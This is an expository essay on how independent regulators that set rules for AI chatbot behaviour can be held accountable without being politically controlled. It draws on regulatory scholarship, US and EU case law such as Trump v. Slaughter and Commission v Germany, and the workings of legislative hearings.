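# Accountability mechanisms for independent regulators that set norms for AI behaviour

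## Independent regulators, accountability and rules for AI behaviour

An independent regulator is a public body that can make or enforce rules and whose individual decisions politicians may not dictate. Examples include competition authorities, telecoms regulators and financial supervisors. Because voters do not choose the people who run these bodies and cannot dismiss them, legislatures hold them accountable through hearings, duties to publish reasons, court review, powers that expire unless the legislature renews them, and external audits. Public bodies have recently begun to write rules about what artificial intelligence (AI) systems tell their users, and accountability is harder to arrange for these rules. Someone has to check the people who write them without letting whichever party won the last election take over the writing.

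### Why legislatures create independent regulators

The most obvious reason for elected politicians to give power to independent regulators is expertise. A telecoms regulator can employ engineers and economists who spend years following one industry, which few legislators have time to do. Another reason is credibility, which *The independence of regulatory authorities* (Gilardi and Maggetti, 2010) explains through the opening of state monopolies to competition. A government that wants private firms to build a rival telephone network must persuade them that it will not rig prices or access after they invest. A regulator that ministers cannot instruct reassures firms more than a minister's promise, because a minister faces elections and may want to please customers or protect the old state company. A government that expects to lose office can also have a selfish reason, since an independent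 regulator can help keep its policy in place under its successors.

Gilardi's scores for formal independence, which cover 16 European countries and seven sectors, fit this account fairly well. Utilities regulators, and to a lesser extent other economic regulators, are more formally independent than authorities for food safety, medicines or the environment. Regulators are also more independent in countries where power changes hands often and few other actors can block a change of policy. But imitation also played a part. As the number of independent regulators grew, other countries and sectors became more likely to adopt the model, until the burden of proof fell on its opponents.

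Rules about how an AI system discusses politics look more like social regulation than like setting phone call prices, so the credibility argument, which is mostly about investors, applies only in part. The argument from elections applies much better, because few people would want a chatbot's account of abortion or taxation to change with each new government.

Formal independence consists of things a statute can fix, such as the length of the chair's term, the grounds for dismissal, the source of the budget and who may overturn a decision. Maggetti compared statutes with actual conduct at 16 European regulators and found that formal independence explained only about 5% of the variation in real independence from politicians. Germany's financial regulator, BaFin, acted more freely than its statute suggested, and the Dutch telecoms regulator less freely. The sample is small, but it gives reason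 to be wary of judging a regulator's independence by its founding law alone.

### What accountability means

People often use "accountability" as a synonym for good government. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), the Dutch public administration scholar Mark Bovens compared the word to "a dustbin filled with good intentions" and proposed a narrow test instead. An actor must have a duty to explain and justify its conduct to a forum, such as a parliament, a court or an audit office; the forum must be able to question the actor and judge its answers; and the actor may face consequences. The forum need not be the actor's boss. Courts, for example, hold regulators to account without setting their policies.

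Scholars have disagreed about whether the definition of accountability should include consequences. Some think that reporting, questioning and judgement are enough. Bovens sides with those who require at least the possibility of a sanction, because without it an actor is only supplying information. He deliberately chose the broad word "consequences" because an ombudsman or audit office often cannot punish anyone but can expose a failure for a parliament to act on.

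Britain's Financial Services Authority (FSA), which supervised banks and other financial firms until 2013, is an example of how an independent regulator can be held to account. Gilardi and Maggetti describe it as independent both on paper and in practice, with more than 2,500 staff and important regulatory powers. The Body of Knowledge on Infrastructure Regulation's *Regulatory Accountability*, a reference text for regulators, lists the usual forums for holding such a body to account: legislative committees, ministerial task forces, government audit offices and, on appeal, the courts. After savers queued in 2007 to empty their accounts at Northern Rock, a mortgage bank the FSA supervised, the House of Commons Treasury Committee questioned the FSA's leaders about what they had missed and reported that the FSA had failed in its duty. The FSA later faced heavier consequences. Writing in 2010,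 Gilardi and Maggetti recorded public blame for its "light-touch" approach and a plan to divide its powers among other agencies, which Parliament then carried out. The committee, however, could not have ordered the FSA to rescue or close a particular bank.

Bovens's test excludes some practices that officials call accountability. Publishing documents gives a forum information, but no particular forum has to read them. Consultation happens before a decision, so the regulator does not justify its conduct and no forum judges it. Posting draft AI guidance online and inviting comments is useful, but does not by itself make a regulator accountable.

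### How a rule reaches a model

An AI behaviour norm is a rule or official guidance on how an AI system should answer, refuse or weigh competing values. Examples include a requirement that chatbots disclose that they are machines and an instruction that a model should not favour a political party. A limit on a data centre's electricity use regulates AI but is not a behaviour norm.

Regulators can change a model's behaviour only through its developer. Large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots, learn first from a large body of text and then from further training in which people or other models grade their answers. Some developers write down what they want from an answer: OpenAI calls its document the Model Spec, and Anthropic calls its version a constitution. A developer that takes a new norm seriously can rewrite this specification so that graders reward different answers.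 It can also change the training text, add a standing instruction that the model receives before every conversation (a system prompt), or filter the model's output. Each of these changes the model's answers across millions of conversations, most of them with people who have never heard of the norm.

Governments already try to influence how AI models are trained and configured. The US General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for federal agencies, issued a contract clause that took effect on 19 October 2026. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) quotes its requirement that contractors make "reasonable efforts to design, train, and configure" a model to prioritise accuracy and acknowledge uncertainty. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) reported that a draft of China's 2026 rules on human-like chatbots required providers to use datasets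 that conform to state-mandated core values, in addition to any filtering of outputs.

There is less evidence about what developers did in response. *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026), from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, reports the regulator's statement that four large AI services (Doubao, Yuanbao, Qwen and Ernie Bot) had tightened their review of training and output content. This is about the most direct public evidence linking a regulator's demand to a model's training, but it is the regulator's account of its own success and includes no figures on how the services' answers changed.

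### Which public bodies already influence AI outputs

At least four public bodies were shaping AI outputs in late 2026, but legislators had designed only one of them to be independent of the executive.

The AI Office is part of the European Commission, the EU's executive. Marcelin (2026), in *Enforcement of the AI Act*, a briefing from the European Parliament's research service, notes that the office alone enforces the AI Act's provisions on general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task. It also produces codes of practice and guidelines, a kind of soft law that firms tend to follow although it does not formally bind them. Its enforcement powers date from 2 August 2026. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) sets out the rules on AI behaviour that apply from then. Chatbots must tell people that they are dealing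 with a machine, and the Act bans systems that manipulate people in harmful ways. Developers of the most advanced models must also address the risk of harmful manipulation. None of these rules prescribes a political view. Sixty independent experts advise the office, but the Commission selects them and they do not make the decisions. National authorities enforce the rules for many other AI systems, and Ireland has opted for a dedicated body, the AI Office of Ireland.

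The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) polices unfair and deceptive business conduct, and Congress designed it to be partly independent of the president. How much of that independence remains is unclear. A court ruling on the removal of US commissioners directly affects it, and the FTC (2026) proposed its policy statement on AI accuracy in July after an executive order directed it to issue one. Techdirt's *The FTC's National Nanny Returns* (2026) recalls an earlier backlash against the agency for intervening in what people should see. In 1978 the FTC proposed limiting television advertising of sugary food during children's programmes. The Washington Post's editorial board mocked the idea, and Congress cut back the agency's powers.

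The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) is part of the Executive Office of the President, so it is not independent of the president. It sets norms for AI behaviour through government purchasing. Prabhakar, R S and colleagues (2026), in *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation*, point out that the United States has no comprehensive federal AI statute and relies heavily on executive policy, existing agency powers and procurement. OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) is a memorandum that sets two principles for agencies buying LLMs. Under "truth-seeking", a model must answer factual questions truthfully and admit uncertainty where the evidence is incomplete or contradictory. Under "ideological neutrality", it must be a nonpartisan tool, and developers must not "intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments" into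 its outputs unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. Agencies must write these principles into contracts, with terms that let them terminate for default if a vendor refuses to correct a violation. The memorandum expressly excludes private uses of AI, but a vendor that sells the same model to everybody may still apply the norm to its other customers.

By October 2026 there was more than one version of this norm, and a developer selling to both the Pentagon and the GSA had to satisfy two texts. The Pentagon issued templates that apply both principles, and *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) reports that the covering memo describes compliance with the White House directives as mandatory. After receiving more than 75 public comments, the GSA mostly dropped the phrase "unbiased AI principles" and removed the ban on partisan or ideological judgements. Its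 clause calls for reasonable efforts towards factual answers, while the government keeps a right to test models for "unsolicited ideological content".

China's regulator has the most openly political norm of the four. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) works under the direction of the Communist Party leadership and is not independent of it. Its 2023 measures on generative AI require, in the translation in Digital Policy Alert's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, that generated content "shall adhere to core socialist values", an official list that includes patriotism and harmony. Xinhua still treated the measures as part of the current framework in September 2026. The CAC and four other state bodies have since added rules for AI services that imitate human company. According to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion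 and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), these rules took effect on 15 July 2026, and Article 8 forbids providers to generate content that violates the same values.

An independent regulator that writes norms for AI behaviour is still mostly an idea. The design of the US Federal Trade Commission comes closest, but its AI proposal began with an order from the president.

### Why these norms are hard to judge

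*An Interactionist View of Accountability* draws on the political scientist Johan Olsen to list a forum's tasks, which are to establish facts, assign causes and responsibility, and apply standards to the conduct and to the reasons given for it. AI behaviour norms make all of these tasks difficult.

Almost everyone agrees that banks should not collapse, so a committee that questions a bank supervisor starts from a common goal. But reasonable people disagree about what a good AI answer to a political question is. The FTC's proposal drew different kinds of objections. Writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, Noble and Tsukayama (2026) argued in *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal* that the government may not make itself "the arbiter of truth" at all. *Proposed Policy Would Create Confusion and Reduce Compliance with Antidiscrimination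 Laws*, a statement by the National Consumer Law Center, disputed the premise that correcting bias in a system makes it less accurate. Further evidence might settle the dispute over accuracy, but not whether a government should judge truth in the first place.

Regulators' performance is also hard to measure. Gilardi and Maggetti observe that independent regulators already have vaguer goals than central banks, which is one reason research on their performance has been inconclusive. A central bank with an inflation target can at least compare actual inflation with the target. OMB's memorandum suggests that agencies may ask vendors for the results of bias tests, for example with pairs of prompts on political topics. A tester might request a poem praising a politician from each of two parties and compare the results. Such a test can detect unequal treatment, but a model would also pass if it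 refused both requests or was equally wrong about both politicians. Hickok (2026), writing for the legal publication Lawfare, criticises the memorandum for letting vendors evaluate themselves. The GSA's clause gives the government the right to test, but the list of things it may test for ends with "other factors determined by the Government", so the buyer can decide what standard to apply.

A supervisor's mistake about one bank first hurts that bank's customers, who know they have lost money and will complain. A mistaken norm for AI behaviour slightly changes a very large number of answers, so no single user loses enough to sue, and most will never notice. Developers notice because they face the fines or lost contracts. An accountability forum is therefore likely to hear much more from them than from the people whose answers changed.

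Causes are the hardest thing to establish, because a norm's effect is mixed with everything else in training. Someone who receives a lopsided answer cannot tell whether the regulator's norm, the training text, the specification or the system prompt produced it. Comparing a model before and after the norm is of limited help, since developers usually change many other things between versions. Two of the American documents make modest attempts to reveal causes. OMB's memorandum lets agencies ask vendors what they altered to comply with another government's regulations, and the GSA's clause gives contractors seven days to report a material change that makes outputs more biased or less truthful. Both disclosures go to the government as a customer, and neither document provides for sharing them with the public or a legislature.

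### An invented norm about competing views

Suppose a legislature sets up a body to set norms for AI behaviour, and the body requires AI systems to present the main competing views when a user asks about a contested moral or political question. This rule is a fair test of whether accountability can work in this field because it is milder than any demand for particular values, and many people would support it on first reading.

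Suppose a rule requires AI models to present the main views on contested questions, and a user asks whether doctors should be allowed to help terminally ill patients die. Before the rule, one model might have argued for a single side and another might have declined to answer. Under the rule, both set out the case from personal autonomy, the worry about pressure on frail or disabled people, and the religious and professional objections. To comply, a developer has to decide which views count as "main", write that decision into its specification and train graders to apply it. The regulator has to decide which questions are "contested", or leave that to the developer. This is easy for assisted dying but harder for the causes of climate change, which politicians dispute far more than climate scientists do. A model that gave both sides equal space on climate change would mislead its users while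 appearing to comply.

A few years later, a legislative committee asks whether the rule has worked. One member thinks it has spread false balance. Another thinks the models still favour one side through the order of their arguments and the warmth of their wording, and brings transcripts as evidence. The regulator replies that nine in ten answers now mention at least two positions. All three may be right. The rule's text cannot settle the matter because it does not specify whether a model may add its own conclusion after the competing views, or how many people must hold a view for it to count as a main one. The regulator will have answered these questions elsewhere, probably in guidance or letters to developers, and the committee will need to see that material before it can judge much.

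## Answering for decisions versus taking orders

Accountability leaves a decision with the regulator, which answers for it afterwards, while control is the power to tell the regulator what to decide or to remove its leaders for deciding otherwise. The committee that investigates the rule on competing views can hold the regulator accountable by demanding its guidance, questioning its chair in public and publishing a harsh report. If the committee could also order the regulator to treat a particular opinion on assisted dying as one of the "main" views, or dismiss the chair for leaving that opinion out, it would be writing the rule itself.

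### Appointment, removal, direction and budget

Politicians control a regulator most directly by instructing it to reach a particular result. Appointment gives them less control because commissioners may not decide as the people who chose them hoped, and legislatures can reduce that control further by setting long terms that end in different years. The FTC, for example, has five seats with staggered seven-year terms, and no more than three members may belong to the same party. Cutting a regulator's budget also harms work that politicians like, but a legislature that votes on the money every year can threaten a cut every year.

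Removal is harder to classify. Koop and Hanretty (2018), in *Political Independence, Accountability, and the Quality of Regulatory Decision-Making*, treat formal independence as legal provisions that make it harder for politicians to influence an agency's decisions in advance, and formal accountability as politicians' legal right to demand information and explanations. A dismissal comes after the decision, so it can look like accountability, but commissioners may anticipate it when they vote. The reason for the dismissal therefore matters. Removing a commissioner for her votes shows her successor how the president wants the next AI rule decided, whereas removing her for taking bribes does not. US statutes often draw this line by allowing removal only "for cause", which for the FTC meant inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance in office.

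Scholars have not always distinguished control from accountability. Koop and Hanretty point out that some measures of independence, including Gilardi's from 2002, treat reporting requirements as reducing a regulator's independence. By that method, a regulator that sends parliament an annual report is less independent than one that sends nothing, even if no politician can change its decisions.

### Where the five tools fall

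All five of the usual accountability tools can turn into control if a legislature designs or uses them badly.

| Tool | What the forum can do about an AI behaviour norm | When it becomes control |
|---|---|---|
| External audit | Publish findings on whether the regulator's work achieves its purpose | Ministers dictate the findings |
| Duty to give reasons | Read and criticise the grounds for the norm | An official can block the norm until the reasons suit him |
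| Judicial review | Strike down an unlawful or badly reasoned norm | Judges write the norm they would have preferred |
| Legislative hearing | Question the regulator's leaders and publish criticism | Members demand a particular result in a pending decision |
| Sunset clause | Let the regulator, its power or its norm expire on a set date | Legislators trade renewal for a particular result |

A court can do far more damage to a norm than an auditor can, but it does not control the regulator. After losing in court, the regulator can usually adopt a different norm, or the same one with better reasons.

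Hearings often mix accountability with control, and the two may look much the same in a transcript. A member who asks why the regulator classed a question as contested wants an explanation, but the same member is giving an instruction if he asks the regulator to reclassify the question before next month's budget vote.

Sunset clauses come closest to giving legislators control over a regulator. If an independent regulator's power to set norms for AI behaviour lapses every five years unless renewed, legislators can let it know, as the date approaches, which chatbot answers on abortion they would like to see. However, the date is known in advance and the vote covers the whole body, so legislators cannot use the clause right after a decision they dislike.

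### Trump v. Slaughter

American judges have disagreed for a century about when a president may remove regulators. Congress created the FTC in 1914 and let presidents remove its commissioners only for cause. In March 2025 President Donald Trump fired the two remaining Democratic commissioners, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. He accused neither of neglect or misconduct, and told them that their continued service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. Slaughter sued, and the lower courts sided with her because of *Humphrey's Executor*, a 1935 case about an FTC commissioner whom Franklin Roosevelt had fired. In that case the Supreme Court unanimously upheld the limits on removal, reasoning that the commission's work was mostly "quasi-judicial and quasi-legislative" and that its members answered to Congress and the courts. On 29 June 2026 the Court overruled that decision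 by six votes to three in *Trump v. Slaughter*.

Chief Justice John Roberts, writing for the majority, starts from the Constitution's grant of "the executive Power" to one person. A president needs deputies to carry out the laws. Unless he can dismiss them, they can use his power against his wishes, and voters cannot fairly hold him responsible for what they do. Roberts borrows James Madison's image of a "chain of dependence", in which officials depend on the president and the president on the public. He argues that once Congress spreads executive power among people the president cannot fire, voters no longer know whom to blame. The FTC issues binding rules, judges cases in-house and sues companies, winning a $2.5 billion judgment against Amazon in 2025. Roberts classes all of these as executive powers and concludes that the president must be able to remove the people who use them.

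Roberts also denies that independence takes politics out of regulation. In his view, commissioners who are free of the president's control often become more obedient to Congress. He supports this with a 2001 article by Elena Kagan, who is now a justice and joined the dissent.

"Accountable" has a narrower meaning in this argument than it had for Bovens, who did not think a forum had to be the actor's boss. By Bovens's test, the dismissals had little to do with accountability, because the president's stated reason concerned his own priorities, not anything the commissioners had failed to justify. The president is accountable to voters, but only weakly. A voter has one vote every four years to express a view on wars, taxes and prices, and is unlikely to base it on how chatbots discuss assisted dying. A second-term president will not face the voters again. But Roberts has a point about blame,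 because if a five-member commission chosen by two presidents adopts an unpopular norm, an angry voter has no obvious person to punish.

In a dissent joined by Kagan and Ketanji Brown Jackson, Justice Sonia Sotomayor accepts that responsiveness to the president is valuable. She argues that stability and impartial administration are also constitutional values, and that Congress and a long line of presidents had balanced all of these when they set up independent commissions. Presidents already had considerable influence. They often named the chair, shaped the budget and could remove anyone who neglected the job, and the FTC's priorities visibly changed from one administration to the next. She also argues that at-will removal defeats the other safeguards, because a president can get round the limit on members from one party by firing everyone from the other. By the time of the ruling, the FTC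 had two commissioners instead of five.

Much of the disagreement is about who may strike the balance. Roberts thinks the Constitution settled it in 1787. Sotomayor says neither she nor the majority knows whether the change will bring the benefits Roberts expects, so she would leave the choice to elected politicians.

Justice Neil Gorsuch voted with the majority but warned about the ruling's consequences. Congress gave independent agencies wide powers to make rules and judge disputes, perhaps because it thought presidents could not direct them. Presidents now control those powers too. In one of the justice's examples, the chairman of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) objected in 2025 to a late-night host's remarks and suggested that the agency would have more work to do unless broadcasters acted. Gorsuch notes that a business might survive an FCC investigation and then face a hostile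 FTC rule. For decades, a White House office has reviewed executive agencies' major draft rules, and a 2025 order extended the review to many independent agencies. It can be hard to tell whether an agency in that position is giving reasons for its decisions or taking orders.

Gorsuch also doubts that expertise ever settled much, since policymaking "almost always requires tradeoffs between competing values". Norms for AI behaviour clearly involve such tradeoffs. If a norm for how AI answers questions about abortion is a value choice, experts have no special right to make it. But the same reasoning raises doubts about leaving the choice to a president whom nearly half the voters opposed, because the norm would also shape the answers those voters receive.

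### The Federal Reserve exception

On the same day, a different majority of the Supreme Court protected the central bank in *Trump v. Cook* (2026). In August 2025 Trump had tried to fire Lisa Cook, one of the Federal Reserve's seven governors, over allegations that she had made false statements on mortgage agreements. No president had fired a governor in the bank's 111-year history. By five votes to four, the Court left in place an order that kept her in office while she challenged the removal.

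Roberts also wrote this opinion, which gives a good legal description of the line between control and accountability. "Cause" for removing a governor depends partly on how serious the alleged misconduct is and how closely it relates to the job. The main question is whether the charge really suggests unfitness or is an excuse to install a "more congenial" replacement. Without such a limit, Roberts reasoned, a governor would have the threat of removal in mind "as he decided what to say and how to vote". Cook was also entitled to an explanation of the evidence, a way to respond and a deadline for doing so. This is close to Bovens's idea of a forum, where questions come before consequences. The Court did not decide whether the allegations were true or serious enough to justify removal.

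The Court treats the Federal Reserve differently for historical reasons. The First Congress chartered a national bank in 1791 and put it under directors who answered to private stockholders, because the founders feared even the suspicion that politicians were manipulating money. A second bank followed in 1816, and Roberts treats the Federal Reserve as their successor. The exception is hard to reconcile with *Slaughter*. Brookings' *Fed independence after Trump v. Cook* observes that, on its own terms, the Court's theory of executive power would seem to cover the Federal Reserve. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026), Justice Amy Coney Barrett saw a "serious tension" between the two decisions. Sotomayor, who joined the majority in *Cook*, asked in her *Slaughter* dissent why a founding-era worry about political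 interference should protect only bodies that influence monetary policy.

### Commission v Germany

The EU's Court of Justice had rejected a similar argument about democracy 16 years earlier. A 1995 EU directive required national data protection authorities to act "with complete independence". Germany's state governments could scrutinise the authorities that supervised private companies' use of personal data, and could cancel or replace those authorities' decisions. Germany argued that democracy required officials who use public power to take instructions from a government that answers to parliament. This resembles Roberts's chain, with parliament in place of the voters.

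In *Commission v Germany* (C-518/07, 2010), the court held that the way German states oversaw their data protection authorities broke EU law. A state government might have reasons to go easy on data protection, for instance because its police or tax office wanted access to a company's records. The court did not require proof that any government had interfered. The risk of political influence was enough, because an authority might show "prior compliance" by making decisions it expected its overseers to accept.

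The court agreed that a public authority free of all parliamentary influence would be unacceptable, but found that complete independence did not require such freedom. Parliament or the government could appoint the authority's leaders, legislation could define its powers and oblige it to report to parliament, and the courts could review its decisions. None of these measures lets a politician decide a case. In 2014 the court ruled against Hungary for ending its data protection commissioner's term early, reasoning that the threat of early dismissal could also produce prior compliance.

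These judgments interpret a directive about data protection, so they do not oblige EU countries to make every regulator independent. The EU's AI Act uses weaker wording, under which national authorities must act "independently, impartially and without bias", and the AI Office is part of the Commission. The German case shows that a legal system can treat reporting, appointment by politicians and court review as sufficient democratic accountability, but not whether regulators under this arrangement make better decisions.

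### Evidence from competition authorities

Koop and Hanretty looked for such evidence among competition authorities, which break up cartels and review mergers. They compared authorities in 30 member countries of the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, between 2005 and 2014. They measured quality using ratings from Global Competition Review, a specialist publisher, which were based on expert opinion and other data about the authorities' enforcement work. They measured formal independence from politicians separately from formal accountability to them. They used an ordered probit regression, a statistical method for ranked outcomes, to find which features went with better ratings.

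Authorities with more formal independence did better work, and the difference was statistically significant. Those with more formal political accountability did no better. Koop and Hanretty had expected accountability to help, partly because psychologists have found that people process information more carefully when they expect to justify themselves. They had also expected it to strengthen the effect of independence by discouraging officials from slacking, but found no evidence of that. Authorities also did better work when they had larger staffs and wider powers, and when their country's civil service was more capable.

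The study cannot prove that independence caused the better work, since countries that leave experts alone may differ from others in unmeasured ways. The accountability result concerns only whether politicians had a legal right to demand explanations, not how often they used it. The definition of accountability also leaves out sanctions, which Bovens considered essential, and accountability to courts. Experts who rate legal and economic analysis may overlook some abuses that hearings exist to expose, such as unfair treatment of a small company.

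Competition law resembles AI behaviour norms only in part. It involves some value judgements, such as whether to protect small shops from a cheaper rival, but most people in the field accept that the aim is to prevent harm from restricted competition, so an outside expert can judge the quality of a merger analysis. An AI norms body would do some work of this kind, such as testing whether models follow a norm, and the finding is a reasonable guide for that work. But experts asked to grade the body's decision on whether a question about abortion or climate change counts as contested would probably grade it partly by their own politics.

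### Independence on paper and in practice

Koop and Hanretty warn that their findings on formal independence do not automatically extend to actual independence. They cite considerable evidence that the two go together, at least in established democracies, while Maggetti found almost no relation among his 16 European regulators. Both may be right, because formal rules that help on average across many countries can still be a poor guide to how independent a particular regulator is. In the United States, Gorsuch points out, presidents had generally respected the independence of the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Federal Election Commission, although neither ever had statutory protection from removal.

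Accountability, like independence, can differ on paper and in practice. In *The Accountability Regimes of Independent Agencies*, a doctoral thesis at the University of Lausanne, Biela (2016) compared four regulators: the Swiss and German authorities for telecoms and for financial services. He recorded which forums, including governments, parliaments, courts and auditors, had a right to information or to impose sanctions, then examined how they used these rights.

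All four regulators faced strong formal accountability, and Biela found no detectable trade-off between it and independence. Four cases from two wealthy neighbouring countries show that a legislature can combine the two, but they cannot rule out a modest trade-off across a larger group of regulators. In practice, however, trust, the pursuit of reputation and ties to international bodies could override the formal arrangements entirely. Most forums managed to compensate for a lack of resources, but informal relations among the forums, and between them and the regulator, limited accountability more. A well-drafted duty to appear before parliament may therefore achieve little if the committee's members trust the regulator too much to press it, or leave the hard questions to the auditors.

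### Whether the public sees presidential control as accountability

The majority in *Slaughter* argued that presidential control makes agencies answer to the people. Two years earlier, Feinstein (2024) had surveyed the public about this idea in *Presidential Administration and the Accountability Illusion*. By his count, eight of the nine justices, including Kagan and Sotomayor, had written or joined opinions endorsing some version of it.

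Feinstein ran two survey experiments with nearly 5,400 participants. Each person read one of 15 short descriptions of an agency facing a policy decision. In some, the president appointed the agency's decision-makers, could remove them for any reason or had the White House review the agency's proposed rules. Others left out presidential control or described an agency protected from it. Participants then rated how "accountable" the agency was to people like them.

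Presidential control did not raise the ratings, and some descriptions that included it scored lower than the neutral version. In the second experiment, agency independence did not raise the ratings either, although it compared favourably with presidential control.

Because Feinstein assigned the descriptions at random, differences in the ratings are good evidence of how people react to these features on paper. He deliberately left "accountable" undefined so that participants would apply their own understanding, and some may have been thinking of honesty or competence. People might also rate an agency differently after living under its rules for years than after reading a few sentences about it. The experiments do not test whether voters punish presidents for agencies' mistakes, which is the part of Roberts's argument that matters most for accountability in Bovens's sense. But they weaken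 the claim that ordinary people feel better represented when the president is in charge. They also do not suggest that calling an AI norms body "independent" will make the public see it as accountable.

### An American AI norms body after Slaughter

Suppose Congress created a five-member commission to write binding norms for chatbots, investigate developers and fine those who broke the rules. Roberts called these powers executive, so the president could dismiss any member over a norm he disliked. The FTC is already in this position. In the month after the ruling, it proposed its policy statement on AI accuracy, as the president had ordered. A commissioner who thought the statement unwise could have voted against it, but the law no longer protected commissioners from being dismissed for such a vote.

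The Federal Reserve exception probably would not help an AI norms body. The Congressional Research Service expects that the Court might look for founding-era precedents when it considers protection for other officials. The early republic had no federal body that supervised what citizens read, and the First Amendment, ratified in 1791, weighs against such supervision. An AI norms body could still borrow Hamilton's argument about money, since people who suspect that the governing party is tuning a chatbot's answers may stop believing any of them.

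*Slaughter* leaves more room for a body with fewer powers. Roberts writes that Congress may set up independent agencies to assist it with its own functions, and he distinguishes the power to sue from powers to investigate and inform. An institute that answers to Congress could therefore test models, question developers and publish recommended norms, but it could not fine anyone. Developers might follow its recommendations anyway, as they often follow soft law. But if the General Services Administration wrote them into federal contracts, a body under the president's control would choose which ones to adopt. The institute would also depend on Congress for its money and its existence, so legislators could pressure it as easily as the president pressures the FTC.

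If Congress insisted on enforcement powers, it could at least make them conditional on the regulator's independence. When the Court finds a removal clause unconstitutional, it usually strikes out that clause and leaves the agency's other powers intact. A commission that Congress trusted with wide powers because it was independent would then keep those powers under the president's control. Gorsuch explains that this is hard to undo because a president is likely to veto any bill that takes power from him, and an override needs two-thirds of both houses. Congress could prevent this by writing into the original statute that the power to make norms ends if a court strikes down the members' protection from removal.

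States have more freedom, because the constitutional clause Roberts relied on governs only the federal executive. A state could still give members of an AI norms body fixed terms and protection from dismissal, as far as its own constitution and federal law allow.

The ruling left all five accountability tools in place, but some would be less useful with a federal commission under the president's control. Its chair could tell a congressional committee what the commission had decided, but might hesitate to explain why if the real reason was a call from the White House. Commissioners from the other party used to supply some of the missing information by publishing dissents, which gave committees and courts a criticism of the majority's reasons. A president who can fire those commissioners can also stop the dissents.

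## Legislative hearings

At a hearing, elected politicians question a regulator in public but cannot change its decision on the spot. A legislature can arrange a hearing within weeks, whereas passing a new law may take years.

### From complaint to reply

Most hearings begin with a report that something has gone wrong. In 2000 Americans learned that failed Firestone tyres had caused more than 100 deaths. Congress ordered the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, to build a database of accident claims and to require tyre-pressure warnings in new cars. In January 2002 the transport department's inspector general, an internal watchdog, reported that NHTSA was behind on both. A House subcommittee held a hearing the next month. *Congress in the Administrative State* (Feinstein, 2018) uses the case to explain how hearings work.

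In the US Congress, only the chair of a committee or subcommittee can formally call a hearing, although chairs usually agree if enough members of their own party ask. Members of the minority party can question witnesses but cannot issue subpoenas.

The committee's staff then request documents and choose witnesses, typically the head of the agency and often the auditor who found the problem. The committee can subpoena a witness who refuses to come, and the full chamber can hold anyone who ignores the subpoena in contempt. Knowingly making a false statement to a committee is a crime. However, an investigation must serve lawmaking, and Congress may not make laws that abridge free speech. A committee therefore cannot compel testimony if the only conceivable purpose is to make such a law. This could matter if a committee summoned an AI developer to explain its model's answers on abortion.

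Legislators question regulators well when they ask for reasons and commitments. Ban and Hill (2025), in *Efficacy of Congressional Oversight*, quote a 2016 hearing on government payments that should not have gone out or were for the wrong amount. The subcommittee's chairman asked a health department official what the department would do differently before the same report came out a year later, leaving the choice of remedy to the department.

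After the hearing, a committee may publish its findings and recommendations. British select committees normally do so, and by convention the government replies within two months. American committees often publish only the transcript. A written reply is useful mainly because the committee can follow up on it at the next hearing.

NHTSA finished the first phase of its database nine months after the hearing and ordered a recall based on it in 2004. Members had also complained about the tyre-pressure rule, but NHTSA issued a weak version, a court struck it down, and the agency was still working on a replacement in September 2004. NHTSA dealt with another of the inspector general's criticisms, about inconsistent recall decisions, before any member of Congress raised it. A study of the database alone would therefore overstate the hearing's influence.

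### Sanctions and the annulment of rules

A committee can embarrass a regulator, but it usually needs the full legislature to punish it. Feinstein describes this as a bargaining problem. After a hearing, the agency can do what the committee wants or refuse. If it refuses, the committee must either ask the whole chamber to act or back down. A committee whose views differ from the chamber's may prefer to back down, because the chamber could rewrite its bill into something the committee likes even less than the agency's policy.

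Public criticism is the quickest sanction and needs no vote. The chief oversight counsel of one congressional committee told Ban and Hill that "when we yell at the [agency], it actually does matter". Legislators can also cut the agency's budget, or amend the law to narrow its powers or give it more precise instructions. An expiry date on those powers gives legislators further leverage.

Annulment cancels a rule while leaving the regulator's powers in place. For decades, US statutes let one or both houses of Congress veto an agency's decision without the president's signature. The Supreme Court ended this in 1983 in *INS v. Chadha*, although Feinstein notes that many committees and agencies still honour informal understandings that work like vetoes. Under the Congressional Review Act of 1996, both houses can pass a resolution disapproving a new rule, but the president must sign it or Congress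 must override a veto. The agency may not then reissue the rule in substantially the same form unless a new law allows it.

The 1996 act can also apply to soft law. In 2018 Congress and the president used it to cancel guidance on car loans from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a financial regulator. Congress could therefore try to annul the FTC's policy statement on AI accuracy if the agency adopts it, but the president who ordered the statement could veto the attempt. Annulment also cancels a whole rule, so legislators who thought the rule on competing views worked badly only for climate change would have to cancel it for assisted dying as well.

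### Police patrols and fire alarms

Legislators cannot inspect everything a regulator does, so they must choose what to examine. In a 1984 article, *Congressional Oversight Overlooked*, the political scientists Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz contrasted two approaches. In "police patrol" oversight, legislators and their staff regularly check samples of an agency's work for problems, whether or not anyone has complained. In "fire alarm" oversight, they give outsiders ways to spot and report problems, such as published draft rules and a right to comment, and step in when somebody objects.

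McCubbins and Schwartz argued that legislators who want to be re-elected will prefer "fire alarms", which means responding to complaints. Finding a problem that no voter has noticed takes time and earns little gratitude, while answering a complaint pleases the person who made it. On this view, a shortage of hearings may mean that few people are unhappy, not that legislators are neglecting oversight. Ban and Hill cite a well-known objection from the political scientist Terry Moe, who argued in 1987 that such theories list Congress's rewards and punishments and then simply assume that agencies respond to them.

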